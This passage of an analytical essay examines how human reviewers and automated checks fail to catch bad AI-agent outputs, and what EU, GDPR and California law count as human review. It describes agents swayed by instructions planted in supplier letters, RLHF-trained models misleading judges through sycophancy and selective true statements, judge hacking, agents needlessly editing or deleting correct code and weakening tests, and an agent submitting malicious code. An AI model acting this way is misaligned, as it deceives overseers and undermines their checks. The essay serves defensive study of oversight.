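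These were favourable conditions, because errors were common and the reviewers were there to edit the outputs, not just approve them. Checking also takes time. In a simulation that the same review cites, clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit a draft note. At that pace, 1,000 outputs would take 75 hours, or about two working weeks.

*A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* found that clinicians in live pilots nearly always had to edit drafted replies before sending them. This does not fit well with the idea that people simply accept whatever a model writes. The doctor sending the message knows the patient, will have to deal with the consequences and often has to type something anyway. Someone who clicks through permission prompts has none of these advantages.

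A reviewer can also use knowledge that isn't in the contract. The purchasing manager may know that supplier A's warehouse flooded at the weekend, or that the Friday deadline moved to Wednesday in a meeting that morning. She could then be right to refuse a memo that is correct in every detail, but her refusal would look like a false alarm to anyone who compared the memo only with the offers. Some of the 49 "mistakes" in a real record may therefore be good decisions that the person keeping the record didn't understand.

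People also sometimes refuse work that an agent pushes them to accept. *UK's AI watchdog catches Anthropic and OpenAI's agent going rogue in test* (Business Standard, 2026) reported on tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. An agent submitted malicious code to a software project, and the maintainer, who decides which changes the project accepts, rejected it. One refusal can't establish a catch rate. Maintainers also have reason to be suspicious of code from strangers, whereas a manager usually regards the company's own agent as a colleague, or at least as equipment that somebody has tested.

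Even good reviewers have trouble catching omissions. *For the record* points out that a reader can correct a wrong statement on the page but has to notice a missing one without any prompt. In the carton memo, the reviewer can compare a wrong price with the supplier's form, but if the memo leaves out B's delivery charge, she has no cue to look for it. The reviewer therefore needs the offers beside the memo, and preferably a list of every charge and condition in them.

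### Changes that raise the catch rate

The remedy with the best evidence is to plant known faults in the reviewer's work. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) asked 102 students to find a letter T among misshapen Ls. In the ordinary version, 10% of 250 displays contained a T. The other version added 50 displays with feedback on the students' answers. For about half the students, all 50 contained a T and were scattered through the session. The rest saw them in one block, and half of those displays contained a T.

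Both arrangements helped the students find more of the Ts in the ordinary displays, where they got no feedback. False alarms stayed below 2.2%, so the students had become better at finding Ts and weren't just answering "yes" more often. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports, however, that in an earlier experiment by Wolfe and others, a burst of frequent targets with feedback was the only one of seven remedies that raised detection, and it also raised false alarms.

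The planted faults have to resemble the real ones. When Becker and colleagues used two targets, T and O, the students improved most on whichever target appeared more often among the planted displays. Eye tracking showed that they looked more readily at shapes that resembled the planted target, but did not inspect more of each display. Further tests suggested that the benefit came from making targets seem more common, and that the feedback alone didn't explain it.

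Airports already do something similar. Their software inserts images of guns or explosives into X-rays of real luggage, and the screener learns afterwards that the threat was artificial. Supervisors can then see whose performance is declining.

A company could mix faulty drafts into its reviewers' queue in the same way. Some should have a wrong price, some should leave out a charge, and some should support the recommendation with an irrelevant quotation, because practice at spotting one kind of fault won't help much with another. The program that releases outputs must recognise the planted drafts and block them even if a reviewer approves them.

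Planted drafts also let the company measure the catch rate, which it can't get from its ordinary records. It needs a fair number of them, because even a reviewer who catches 30 out of 50 could plausibly have a true rate anywhere from 46% to 74%. Planting 50 is feasible for someone who approves hundreds of messages a week. The purchasing manager reads one memo a week, so if the company planted a fault in every tenth memo, it would take about ten years to reach 50. A short practice session with a dozen faulty memos seems more realistic for her, though nobody has shown how long the benefit would last.

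Another approach is to warn the reviewer about particular outputs. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a preprint, describes a randomised trial in which 72 doctors with AI training diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors, and this time all the doctors received them. Half the doctors also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and, for each case, an accuracy rating with a red, amber or green light. This rating was the average of ratings from three language models of different families.

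The doctors with the ratings scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could be as small as 1.4 points or as large as 13.9. The trial tested the two kinds of information together, so we can't tell whether the benchmark figure helped at all. The light probably mattered more, since it was specific to the case and a general warning gives no clue about which output to distrust. But if the three models overlook the same error, the doctor sees a green light on a wrong diagnosis and might check it less carefully than she would have without the light.

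Becker and colleagues list visual search experiments in which researchers tried to reduce the low-prevalence effect by forcing people to wait before answering, showing them which parts of the picture they hadn't looked at, or splitting the picture into halves. None of these reduced the effect. Disabling the "Approve" button for 30 seconds is therefore likely to delay reviewers without helping them catch more bad outputs. Studies of whether adding a second searcher helps have had conflicting results.

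Some experiments on motivation are more promising. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that unequal rewards for different targets reduced the low prevalence effect, and *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* reports a benefit from interest in the task itself. A company that pays or praises its reviewers for speed is rewarding the wrong behaviour. It could instead credit them for each planted fault they find and count wrong refusals against them only if there are too many.

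The wording of the question can also matter. Becker and colleagues describe an experiment by Taylor and others in which people picked the item that looked most like a target instead of deciding whether a target was present, and the effect of rarity disappeared. This method doesn't work for airport screening because it flags an item in every bag. When other researchers also asked whether the chosen item was a target, people started missing rare targets again.

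For a memo, the approval page might avoid the second question by asking the manager to mark the figure or claim she trusts least, then showing her the passage in the supplier's offer that it came from. She would have to check something every week, even when the memo seems fine, but this would take a minute at most. Nobody appears to have tested this on agents' outputs, and after a few months she might just mark the first figure on the page.

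Reducing the number of approvals should help too, but probably only modestly, since the testers in Anthropic's test missed about five in six dangerous commands even early in the session. A company gets more from its reviewers if, besides sending them fewer outputs, it shows them the evidence, uses programs to check whatever programs can check, and gives reviewers enough time to disagree.

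## What the law counts as human review

The EU's AI Act does not require anyone to approve the carton memo, because the memo stays inside the company and is not used to make decisions about anyone's job, loan or medical treatment. Approval becomes a legal matter mainly when an organisation publishes an agent's text to inform the public, or uses an agent's output to make a serious decision about someone.

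Suppose a manager approves 200 outputs in an hour, or one every 18 seconds, without opening any of the sources. Whether this counts as human review depends on the kind of output and on which law applies: the AI Act, the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) or California's new law on dismissals.

| Rule | Outputs covered | Applies from | Do the 200 approvals count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | Published text on matters of public interest | 2 August 2026 | No, under official guidance |
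| AI Act, Article 14 | Outputs of high-risk systems | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028 | Unclear |
| AI Act, Article 14(5) | Matches from remote biometric identification | 2 December 2027 | No, if she is the only reviewer |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Decisions with serious effects on a person | May 2018 | Probably not |
| California, SB 947 | Discipline and dismissal of employees | 1 July 2027 | No, if the employer relied mainly on the software |

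### Published text

Under Article 50(4), an organisation must label text that it writes or alters with AI and publishes to inform the public on a matter of public interest. It can leave out the label if a person has reviewed the text or had editorial control over it, and someone holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The article doesn't require human review, because a publisher can label the text instead.

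The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain these terms. Text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of people can read it, so text on a company's internal network doesn't count. Matters of public interest include politics, public services, health and much of economic life. An AI-written report for investors on a listed company's website needs a label or a review, but an ordinary product description doesn't, unless it makes claims about matters such as health or safety. A report like the one Deloitte wrote on Australia's welfare system would presumably count if a European ministry published it.

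The European Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The review must at least include checking the facts. Editorial control means that a responsible editor can approve, change or reject the text on substantive grounds, and does so in practice. Spell-checking, automated review, merely having an editorial policy and "cursory editorial approval without substantive engagement" don't qualify.

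The manager's 200 approvals don't meet this standard, because she hasn't looked at the sources and can't check an article's facts in 18 seconds. They might meet it if a knowledgeable colleague had already checked every article, since several people can share the review. With very short texts, it is harder to judge whether a quick approval is enough. The Commission's examples of sufficient review include an AI-written safety warning that a public official approves before release. An official could read a two-line storm warning in a few seconds, but she would still need to know that it matched the forecast.

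Automated review is not human review, but the guidelines leave unclear, in a way that matters for output contracts, whether a person has checked the facts if a program matches the quotations to their sources and she examines everything else. She probably has, provided she looks at the program's results and judges whether the quotations support the text. A cautious publisher would also have her open some of the sources.

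Any substantive change that an AI system makes after the review cancels the exception. If a newspaper has an agent shorten an approved article, the newspaper must either have someone review the shortened version or label it. Tying the approval to a hash of the text would make this change detectable.

The person or company with editorial responsibility must have ultimate legal responsibility for the publication, and readers should be able to find out who that is and how to contact them. A publisher that breaks the labelling rule risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two.

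The guidelines are not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) can settle what the Act means. A publisher could argue in court that a quick approval counts as human review. That argument looks weak, because accepting it would let anyone avoid the label by paying someone to click "approve".

### High-risk systems

Article 14 covers systems that the Act classifies as high-risk, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and education. In July 2026, the EU postponed the article through an amending law known as the Omnibus. It will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws regulate. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the same dates.

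A system already in use before its compliance date has to comply only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A company that starts using a hiring agent in 2027 might therefore never have to meet Article 14, as long as the agent's design doesn't change significantly. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design stays the same.

The article mainly governs how the provider, usually the developer, builds a system. The amended text, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires the provider to enable the people who oversee the system to do the following, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

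- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system to a safe halt with a "stop" button or something similar

Suppose the manager's 200 outputs are recommendations to reject job applicants. Article 14 sets no minimum time for reviewing each one and doesn't require her to open the applications. Even if the provider supplied a manual, a warning about automation bias, an explanation of every recommendation, an override button and a stop button, she could still approve everything unread. The clause on automation bias is particularly weak because, in the experiments described earlier, instructions didn't prevent the bias.

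A regulator would have a better argument under the article's general requirement that people can "effectively" oversee the system. If the software moves on after 18 seconds, its design prevents effective oversight, but if she can take as long as she likes and doesn't, the fault lies more with her or her employer. Article 26 requires the employer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. Enough time could count as support, but Article 26 doesn't mention time.

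*How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes tests that range from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. The manager could pass a checklist that required an override button and a training certificate, but she would probably fail an experiment with planted faults. The Act also requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14 and 26, which could set a clearer standard.

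Article 14 is much stricter about remote biometric identification, which recognises people at a distance, for example by their faces in camera footage. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified and confirmed it. The reason given in the Act's preamble, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, is that a wrong match has serious consequences. The rule doesn't apply to policing, migration, border control or asylum, where a wrong match can also do great harm, if EU or national law considers it disproportionate.

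If the manager alone approves the 200 matches, the organisation clearly breaks the two-person rule. Having a colleague also approve them just as quickly meets the required number of reviewers, but the word "verified" suggests that each reviewer has to compare the images. The article doesn't define "verified".

### Automated decisions about a person

Article 22 of the GDPR protects people from decisions based solely on automated processing if these have legal effects or affect them in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives two examples, the automatic refusal of an online credit application and recruitment without human intervention. The law allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, if other legislation authorises them, or if the person explicitly consents. Where the company relies on a contract or consent, the person still has the right to obtain human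 intervention, to give their view and to contest the decision. The law firm Bristows, in *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, explains that the CJEU treats Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, so it applies even if the person doesn't invoke it.

The manager's case depends on the word "solely". If a click were enough to make a decision partly human, companies could easily avoid the rule. In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data-protection authorities therefore required meaningful human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

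The CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, shows how the court treats a company's claim that someone else makes the decision. OQ, a woman in Germany, was refused a loan after the credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to show her its data on her and erase what she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It argued that its customers made the actual decisions.

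The court held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. According to Verfassungsblog (2023), the court relied on the German court's finding that a low score led a bank to refuse the loan "in almost all cases". It also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal had counted as the decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the lender couldn't have explained it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

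If the manager approves 200 loan refusals from the agent, her review probably doesn't take them outside Article 22. She has the authority to change them, but she hasn't considered the applicants' data as the 2018 guidelines require. The SCHUFA judgment supports this conclusion, since the agent's recommendation settles the result in practice. But it doesn't quite decide the case, because it concerned a score that one company passed to another, not a reviewer who approves her own company's recommendations.

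The phrase "in almost all cases" is also hard to apply to reviewers, because a high approval rate doesn't show whether they are careless. A company needs other evidence that the manager's involvement was meaningful, such as which files she opened and her reasons for overruling the agent. It could store this with the approval record.

### Dismissals in California

Governor Gavin Newsom signed California's SB 947, known as the "No Robo Bosses Act", on 30 September 2026. It covers software that produces a score, classification or recommendation to assist or replace human judgement. The National Law Review's *California’s ‘No Robo Bosses Act’* notes that this could include attendance trackers and customer ratings as well as generative AI.

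Under the law, an employer may not rely solely on such software to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies primarily on the software, it must direct a person to corroborate the decision with the data behind the output or with other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the person can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it for the decision.

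This is the clearest of the rules about what a reviewer has to look at. If the manager approves 200 dismissals without opening the sources and has no other information about the employees, she hasn't corroborated anything. The employer could claim that it didn't rely "primarily" on the software, and the law doesn't define that word. But the employer would have to explain what else the decisions were based on, which would be difficult if the manager spent 18 seconds on each.

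It is less clear how thorough the corroboration must be. Suppose the software recommends dismissing someone for 12 late arrivals, and the manager opens the attendance log and counts 12. She has confirmed the figure, but the log may not show that the employee had permission to start late on those days. The ban on using incomplete or misleading output applies if she notices the problem. Courts will have to decide whether she must ask the employee's supervisor.

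The law is narrower than a bill of the same name that Newsom vetoed in 2025. According to the National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*, the earlier bill also covered hiring, promotion and most other employment decisions. If the manager used an agent to reject 200 applicants, SB 947 wouldn't apply, but the GDPR could.

The Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law. According to the legislative summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026), an earlier draft also let workers sue for damages, but lawmakers removed that clause. The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If each unlawful dismissal counts as one violation, 200 of them might cost an employer $100,000, which may be less than the cost of reviewing them properly.

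The required notice may put more pressure on employers. According to the National Law Review's *California Passes No Robo Bosses Act*, an employer that relies primarily on the software must tell the employee so in writing and confirm that a person reviewed and corroborated the output. If a manager only clicked "Approve" on decisions about 200 employees, the employer would have to send each of them a false statement.

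## Output that meets the contract but serves the wrong end

The purchasing manager can open the sources, take her time and still approve a memo that serves someone else's interest. If every statement in the memo is true and the recommendation looks reasonable, nothing obvious would lead her or the program to stop it.

### What counts as misdirected

An output is misdirected if it meets three conditions:

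- It passes every check that the program runs.
- It looks acceptable to a competent reviewer who sees what the approval page shows.
- An end other than the owner's shaped what it says or leaves out, so it serves the owner less well than the agent's material allowed.

The wrong end could be a supplier's sales, a high score in training, or a badly worded goal, and it doesn't have to be the model's own. If the agent misses a line in an offer, its output serves no other end and the mistake is an ordinary error, even if it costs the company just as much.

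A memo can meet all three conditions and still leave out a drawback that the carton contract requires, because no program can reliably test that clause.

| Kind of bad output | Example | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Malformed | The memo leaves out supplier C | The schema |
| False | It gives B's price as €1.20 instead of €1.02 | B's form |
| Openly forbidden | It recommends an order for €2,900, above the €2,500 limit | The business rule |
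| Misdirected | It praises B's price per carton and never adds the delivery charge | Knowing what the company wants and what the agent left out |

These kinds can overlap. An agent that favours B might also invent a lower price for it, but the price check could then catch the false price.

### Four supplier memos

In the usual three-offer example, A costs €2,200 in total and B costs €2,280. In a selective memo, the agent recommends B because it charges less per carton than A and delivers a day before the deadline. Both reasons are true, and B's €240 delivery charge appears in the price table as the contract requires, but the order would still cost €80 more than it should. The manager could find this by adding up the figures, but the reasons given don't prompt her to. The memo is misdirected if something other than the company's interest led the agent to pick those facts.

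Now suppose A's letter mentions a €150 charge for pallets, and the suppliers' online form has no field for it. With the charge, A costs €2,350, which is €70 more than B. The memo recommends A, and all its figures match the forms. If the agent overlooked the charge, this is an ordinary error. If A's letter contained an instruction to leave the charge out of summaries, and the agent obeyed, the memo is misdirected. The text is the same in both cases, so nobody can tell from the memo alone whether it meets the definition.

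Ties are harder to classify. If A and B both charge €2,200 and deliver on Wednesday, a memo recommending A is defensible and not misdirected, because B would have served the company no better. But if every tie goes to A for a year, B may stop making good offers, and the company then pays more. The series of memos would serve A at the company's expense, even though each memo was fine. If a coin decided each tie, A would win ten in a row only about once in 1,000 tries. Even so, such a run might have a trivial cause, such as an agent that picks the first supplier on the list. Only an audit of many memos can reveal the pattern.

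The last memo honestly recommends A, but the manager dislikes it because she has bought from B for ten years and gets on well with its sales representative. The memo serves the aim of its owner, the company, so it is not misdirected. If she refuses it because A's warehouse has flooded, it is only out of date. If the company treated all her refusals as signs of misdirection and trained the agent to avoid them, the agent would learn to write misdirected memos that recommend B because she likes them.

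### How the agent could come to favour B

The selective memo could have at least four different causes:

| Source | How it produces the memo | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Badly stated goal | The instructions ask for the lowest price per carton among suppliers that deliver in time | Rewriting the instructions |
| Learned proxy | Training rewarded memos that managers approved, and those managers liked B | Changing what training rewards |
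| Planted instruction | B's letter tells the agent to compare prices per carton only | Stopping the agent from obeying text in offers |
| An aim of the model's own | Orders from B happen to further something the model pursues | Replacing the model |

The program and the manager receive the same text in each case. A refusal would stop the memo but wouldn't show the company which of the four problems it has, and regenerating the memo might produce the same recommendation in better prose.

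*Decision Intelligence Runtime* (Huk, 2026) gives an example of a badly stated goal. A company tells an agent to keep customers from cancelling and caps discounts at 15%. The agent offers 14.9% to everyone who threatens to leave. Every offer is within the cap, but if the company makes €20 profit on a €100 subscription, the discount removes about three-quarters of it. Huk's document is a design proposal, so the example shows how the problem could arise, not how often it does. He also describes an agent whose goal becomes wrong because the world changes. It bids up to $5 for each new customer and keeps doing so after the average customer's value has fallen to $4.

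*Fixed or Deleted?* (2026) shows something similar in a coding experiment. The researchers asked agents to review and fix five code changes that had nothing wrong with them. Working alone, Claude Sonnet 5.5 edited the code in all 25 runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 16 of 25. Claude Fable 5.1 edited it in 20 runs and deleted the whole feature in the other five. A request to "fix" code perhaps implies that it is broken, and an agent that returns a change appears to have done its job. When an external checker first reported that it had found nothing to act on, the agents left the code alone in all 75 runs.

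Text in an agent's input can steer the agent without containing an explicit instruction. In another of Huk's examples, a customer demands a refund for a slightly late parcel because it has ruined her wedding. Company policy allows refunds only once a parcel is 48 hours late, but the agent grants the refund anyway, and the amount is small enough to pass the numerical check.

A model might have an aim of its own. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) concluded that agents at AI companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start running without humans knowing.

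### Training that rewards approval

Researchers have run the most experiments on the learned proxy. Many developers train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rate a model's answers, a second model (the proxy) learns to predict their ratings, and training then adjusts the first model to get higher predicted ratings. The developer wants good answers, but the training rewards answers that look good to the raters. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) analyses how a bias in such ratings can make a model agree with its users too readily.

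Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether this training also makes wrong answers harder to spot. They had 35 people judge answers to questions about long texts, with three minutes for each, and ten students judge short programs, with ten minutes for each. The judges saw answers from models before and after RLHF without knowing which was which. Training raised the share of answers they approved but barely raised the share that were correct. The judges also accepted more of the wrong answers:

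| Task and training reward | Wrong answers accepted before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward specific to the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Some of the misleading answers resembled the selective memo. The trained model picked passages from the text that supported its wrong answer, so even a judge who looked them up could be fooled. Some of its wrong programs passed every test the judges wrote, whereas the wrong programs it wrote before training usually failed the first test. This is not very surprising, since the training had rewarded programs for passing the two simplest tests.

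But these results may be weak evidence about ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll reviewed the original study's code and reported major bugs that made the set-up unrealistic and prone to producing this sort of behaviour. They corrected one of the experiments and found no support for the original claim. In a longer version, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they admit that their own evidence is not comprehensive. The original study therefore can't establish that standard RLHF has this effect, but its outputs still show what a wrong answer can look like when training has gone badly.

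A later paper, *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025), studied a case closer to the carton memo, in which an assistant helps people choose among three products. The assistant has some or all of the product details, while the customer sees only the prices. The paper compared models before and after RLHF aimed at customer satisfaction. When the cheapest product lacked a feature the customer wanted, Llama-3-8b claimed the product had it in 11.8% of cases before RLHF and 67.9% afterwards. When the model had no information about the feature, the figure rose from 20.9% to 84.5%. Its internal estimates of what was true changed much less than its claims, so RLHF seems to have reduced its tendency to report the truth, not its ability to recognise it.

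Those claims were false, and a check against the product details would catch them. But Liang and colleagues also measured paltering, or misleading people with true statements, such as praising a fund's past returns while leaving out its high risk. It rose by 57.8%, more than the other three kinds of misleading language they measured. The loss it caused to people choosing a product nearly doubled, and after training it did more harm than claims without evidence. The models they tested were small and are now old, and another model did most of the labelling. People often disagreed about what counted as misleading, although the labelling model matched the majority in 70% to 90% of cases.

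In the same study, asking a model to reason before answering made paltering more common, with a rise of 11.5% for GPT-4o mini. Letting the carton agent compare offers in working notes may help it get the answer right, but doesn't guarantee that the reasons in the memo will be candid.

Training against a sceptical audience isn't a safe remedy either. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (2026), researchers rewarded models only for changing a listener's beliefs. With stubborn listeners, invented claims rose from about one per game to more than six after 100 training steps. A company that trained its agent on approvals from its strictest reviewer might get similar results, though a source check could at least catch invented claims.

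Machine reviewers have the same weakness. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) describes a small model that learned to win a larger model's approval for its answers to arithmetic problems. The larger model accepted one fluent answer that added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31 instead of 41. The small model's accuracy stayed flat under this training but rose by about five percentage points when the researchers rewarded correct answers instead.

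### Why passing both checks is not enough

The case against relying on the contract and the reviewer has three premises and a conclusion:

1. The program tests only what the contract states.
2. The manager judges mainly what the approval page shows her.
3. Misdirection can lie in something that the contract doesn't state and the page doesn't show.
4. So an output can pass the program's checks and the manager's review and still be misdirected.

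Almost by definition, the program tests only what the contract states. The company could add a clause such as "the memo serves the company's interest" and have another model judge whether the memo meets it, but the program would then test only whether the memo persuades that model.

The claim about the manager needs the word "mainly" because she may remember a pallet charge from last year or open A's letter out of curiosity. The more she knows and looks up, the weaker this premise becomes.

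The third premise needs only one possible case, and the memo without the pallet charge is one. Suppose the forms are identical in two different weeks. In the first week, A's letter mentions no pallet charge, so recommending A is right. In the second, the letter contains the charge and an instruction to hide it, and the agent writes the same memo apart from the dates. A program and a manager who see only the memo and the forms can't tell which memo is honest, however carefully they check, so they will either approve both or refuse both.

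The argument shows that misdirected output can get through, but not how often it does. It also applies to a memo by a human buyer who wants to do B a favour, a risk companies have lived with for a long time. Agents mainly change the scale of that risk, because one model can write memos for every department, with the same bias in all of them.

### Whether a better contract could state the goal

One reasonable response is for the company to write down what it wants. This works for the selective memo, because a rule on total cost would block it.

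Companies often neglect goals they could measure. *Merged, Not Measured* (2026) examined changes that coding agents made to speed up software. More than a third altered the project's tests, but only one in nine included a performance test. Tests can also exist without checking anything. Banik (2026), in *All Smoke, No Alarm*, studied 86,156 changes to test files by five coding agents and found that 80.2% contained weak checks or no explicit ones. Most of them would satisfy a contract that requires "a test file with every change". Better clauses would prevent a lot of bad output in these cases.

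The reply works less well for the pallet charge, because the company can require the agent to add that charge only if someone knows it exists. A clause that covers "all charges" states the goal, but the program can't enforce it without a list of charges, which somebody has to compile from the letters. If the agent compiles the list, it can leave a charge out.

Huk argues that no contract can be complete on the first day. Real work brings unforeseen cases, safe limits often become clear only with experience, and agents meet rules in ways that the rule writers never imagined. He suggests starting with hard limits on irreversible actions, then adding clauses as problems appear. A person approves each new version. The new version first runs alongside the old one, for example over 200 decisions, so that the company can see which outputs the new one would wrongly block.

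Huk himself points out two weaknesses in this method. Harmful outputs keep getting through until someone notices the pattern and changes the contract. The record is also biased, because an agent with a $1,000 order limit never proposes a $5,000 order, so the company never finds out whether the limit blocks good decisions.

Adding clauses can also make a contract reject good work, and the written goal is usually still a simplification of the real one. OpenAI found that the tests used to grade coding agents were sometimes too strict, because the original programmers had written them to confirm one particular solution rather than to define what any correct solution must do. If the carton contract required the memo to recommend the supplier with the lowest total in the forms, it would block a memo that correctly recommended B because of A's pallet charge.

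### Whether an expert would notice

Experts notice many things that automatic tests miss. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) tested this with SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real problems from open-source software projects, with automatic tests to grade an agent's solutions. Four maintainers from three of those projects reviewed 296 solutions by AI agents and decided whether they would accept each one into the project, without knowing whether a person or an agent had written it.

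Maintainers don't always agree with each other, so METR also gave them 47 human solutions that the projects had accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68% of these. After adjusting for this, METR found that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the agents' solutions that passed the tests. The agents' average score was about 24 percentage points lower by the maintainers' judgement than by the automatic tests.

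The maintainers rejected some solutions for poor style, some for breaking other code and some for failing to solve the problem. Only the last group clearly passed the tests without achieving what the owner wanted, and METR didn't investigate why the agents wrote them. The agents had one attempt each and received no feedback, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so current agents may do better. The study is good evidence that code can pass tests and still be unacceptable. It also supports expert review, because the maintainers caught problems that the tests missed.

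But these faults were in code that the maintainers could read. An expert can't tell as easily by reading whether a change makes a program faster. *Merged, Not Measured* examined 30 changes that maintainers had accepted as speed improvements. Nine of them brought no significant improvement or made the program slower in its main use. In most cases the accompanying tests also passed on the old code, so they couldn't show that anything had improved. Even maintainers with more expertise would have needed to measure the speed.

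An omission can get past an editor even when the missing fact is common knowledge. In September 2024, the American sports broadcaster ESPN began publishing machine-written match reports and promised that a human editor would review each one. Within days, it published one on the last professional match of the footballer Alex Morgan, who had won two World Cups with the United States. The 215-word report gave the result, described the goals and praised one of her teammates but, as Awful Announcing (2024) pointed out, did not mention Morgan.

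Alex Morgan had announced her retirement three days earlier, and 26,516 people came to see her off, according to ABC News' *Alex Morgan says goodbye in San Diego to crowd of 26,500*. ESPN added her to the report the next morning.

Awful Announcing accepts that the original report was arguably all accurate, and says it is unclear whether the editor missed the omission or thought it didn't matter. ESPN had published a separate article about Morgan's farewell, so the editor may have considered the subject covered. Nothing suggests that anyone wanted to hide the farewell. The report seems to have served the narrow purpose of summarising who scored and who won, while ESPN's stated aim was to give fans better coverage of neglected sports. If so, the report fits the definition, and the likely cause is a badly stated goal.

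ESPN's editors have also let through plainer mistakes. Front Office Sports' *ESPN Blames Human for Headline Error in AI Article* (2026) describes a report on a basketball game that the Houston Rockets won, under a headline that said the Denver Nuggets had won. ESPN blamed its human editing and said that an editor reads every article before publishing it. The headline was false, and a program could have checked it against the score. A similar check would have revealed Morgan's absence only if someone had first written down that the report should mention her.

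Expertise helps reviewers most when the fault is visible in the output or they already know what the output should contain. Even then, they miss many bad outputs.

### How far narrow outputs help

Another approach is to give the agent fewer possible outputs to choose from. Information theory measures this range of choice in bits. A choice among *n* equally likely options carries log₂ *n* bits, so choosing one of three suppliers carries about 1.6 bits, or 2 bits if the agent can also answer "none".

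Suppose that about 30 words could plausibly come next at each point in a piece of prose. Each word then carries about 4.9 bits, and 100 words carry about 490. Thirty is a guess, but any reasonable number gives several hundred bits. Since every extra bit doubles the number of possible outputs, the agent has far more ways to write 100 words of reasons than to name a supplier.

An agent that can only name a supplier can't emphasize the price per carton or obscure a drawback in a long sentence. This matters because plausible reasons can make a wrong answer more likely to be accepted, as *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026) found for models that judge answers to questions about images. Telling the judges to decide conservatively raised their rejection of wrong answers by 25% compared with explanations alone, and having them answer the question themselves first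 raised it by 13%. The conservative instruction's effect varied a lot between judges, and one did slightly worse with it.

Huk uses the same idea to detect agents swayed by emotional stories. He recommends a small, specially trained classifier that reads the agent's reasons and returns only a yes or no and a confidence score. He warns that a general-purpose model might be as susceptible to the wedding story as the agent was.

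However, the number of bits doesn't measure the harm. If the agent names C, the cartons arrive on Monday and the company has none on Friday. If it names B every week at the usual prices, the company loses €80 a week, or €4,160 a year. The choice among three suppliers is enough to cause either outcome. The prose in a misdirected memo does harm only by helping to persuade the manager to approve a bad choice, because the order itself depends only on the supplier and the quantity.

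Removing the prose also makes it harder for her to spot the agent's mistakes. If the memo says only "B", she has to compare the offers herself or trust the agent. If it gives reasons, she may notice that they ignore the delivery charge. Narrow outputs therefore suit cases where someone can work out the right answer independently, since one-word answers are easy to compare.

Many agents have to write prose because it is their product. Among the 6,003 public workflows that Tang and colleagues examined, 31% used a language model mainly to generate text and only 10% mainly to classify things. Nobody can reduce a match report or a reply to a customer to 1.6 bits. The carton company has more freedom because it can let only the supplier field trigger the order and send the reasons only to the manager. The agent then has few ways to affect the order directly, but it can still use several hundred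 bits of text to persuade her.

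## Combining checks that fail in different ways

A misdirected memo, which meets its contract and looks acceptable but serves someone else's purpose, can get past both the program and the purchasing manager. The company might add a third check, such as a second model that reviews the memo. How much this helps depends on how often the new check catches what the others miss.

### When another check helps

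Suppose three checks each miss 30% of bad outputs (all the numbers in this part are invented). If the misses are independent, each check is as likely to catch a bad output that the others missed as any other. The share of bad outputs that gets past all three is then 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3, or 2.7%.

A memo might leave out supplier A's €150 pallet charge. The contract has no rule about pallets, so it misses every such memo, even if it catches 70% of bad memos overall. The second model still misses 30% of these memos. The manager sees that a machine has approved the memo, relaxes because of automation bias, and misses 60% of those that remain. The share that gets through is 1 × 0.3 × 0.6, or 18%, nearly seven times as much.

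To judge a new check, the company therefore needs to know how often the check misses the bad outputs that existing checks let through. The new check's overall miss rate can be very misleading.

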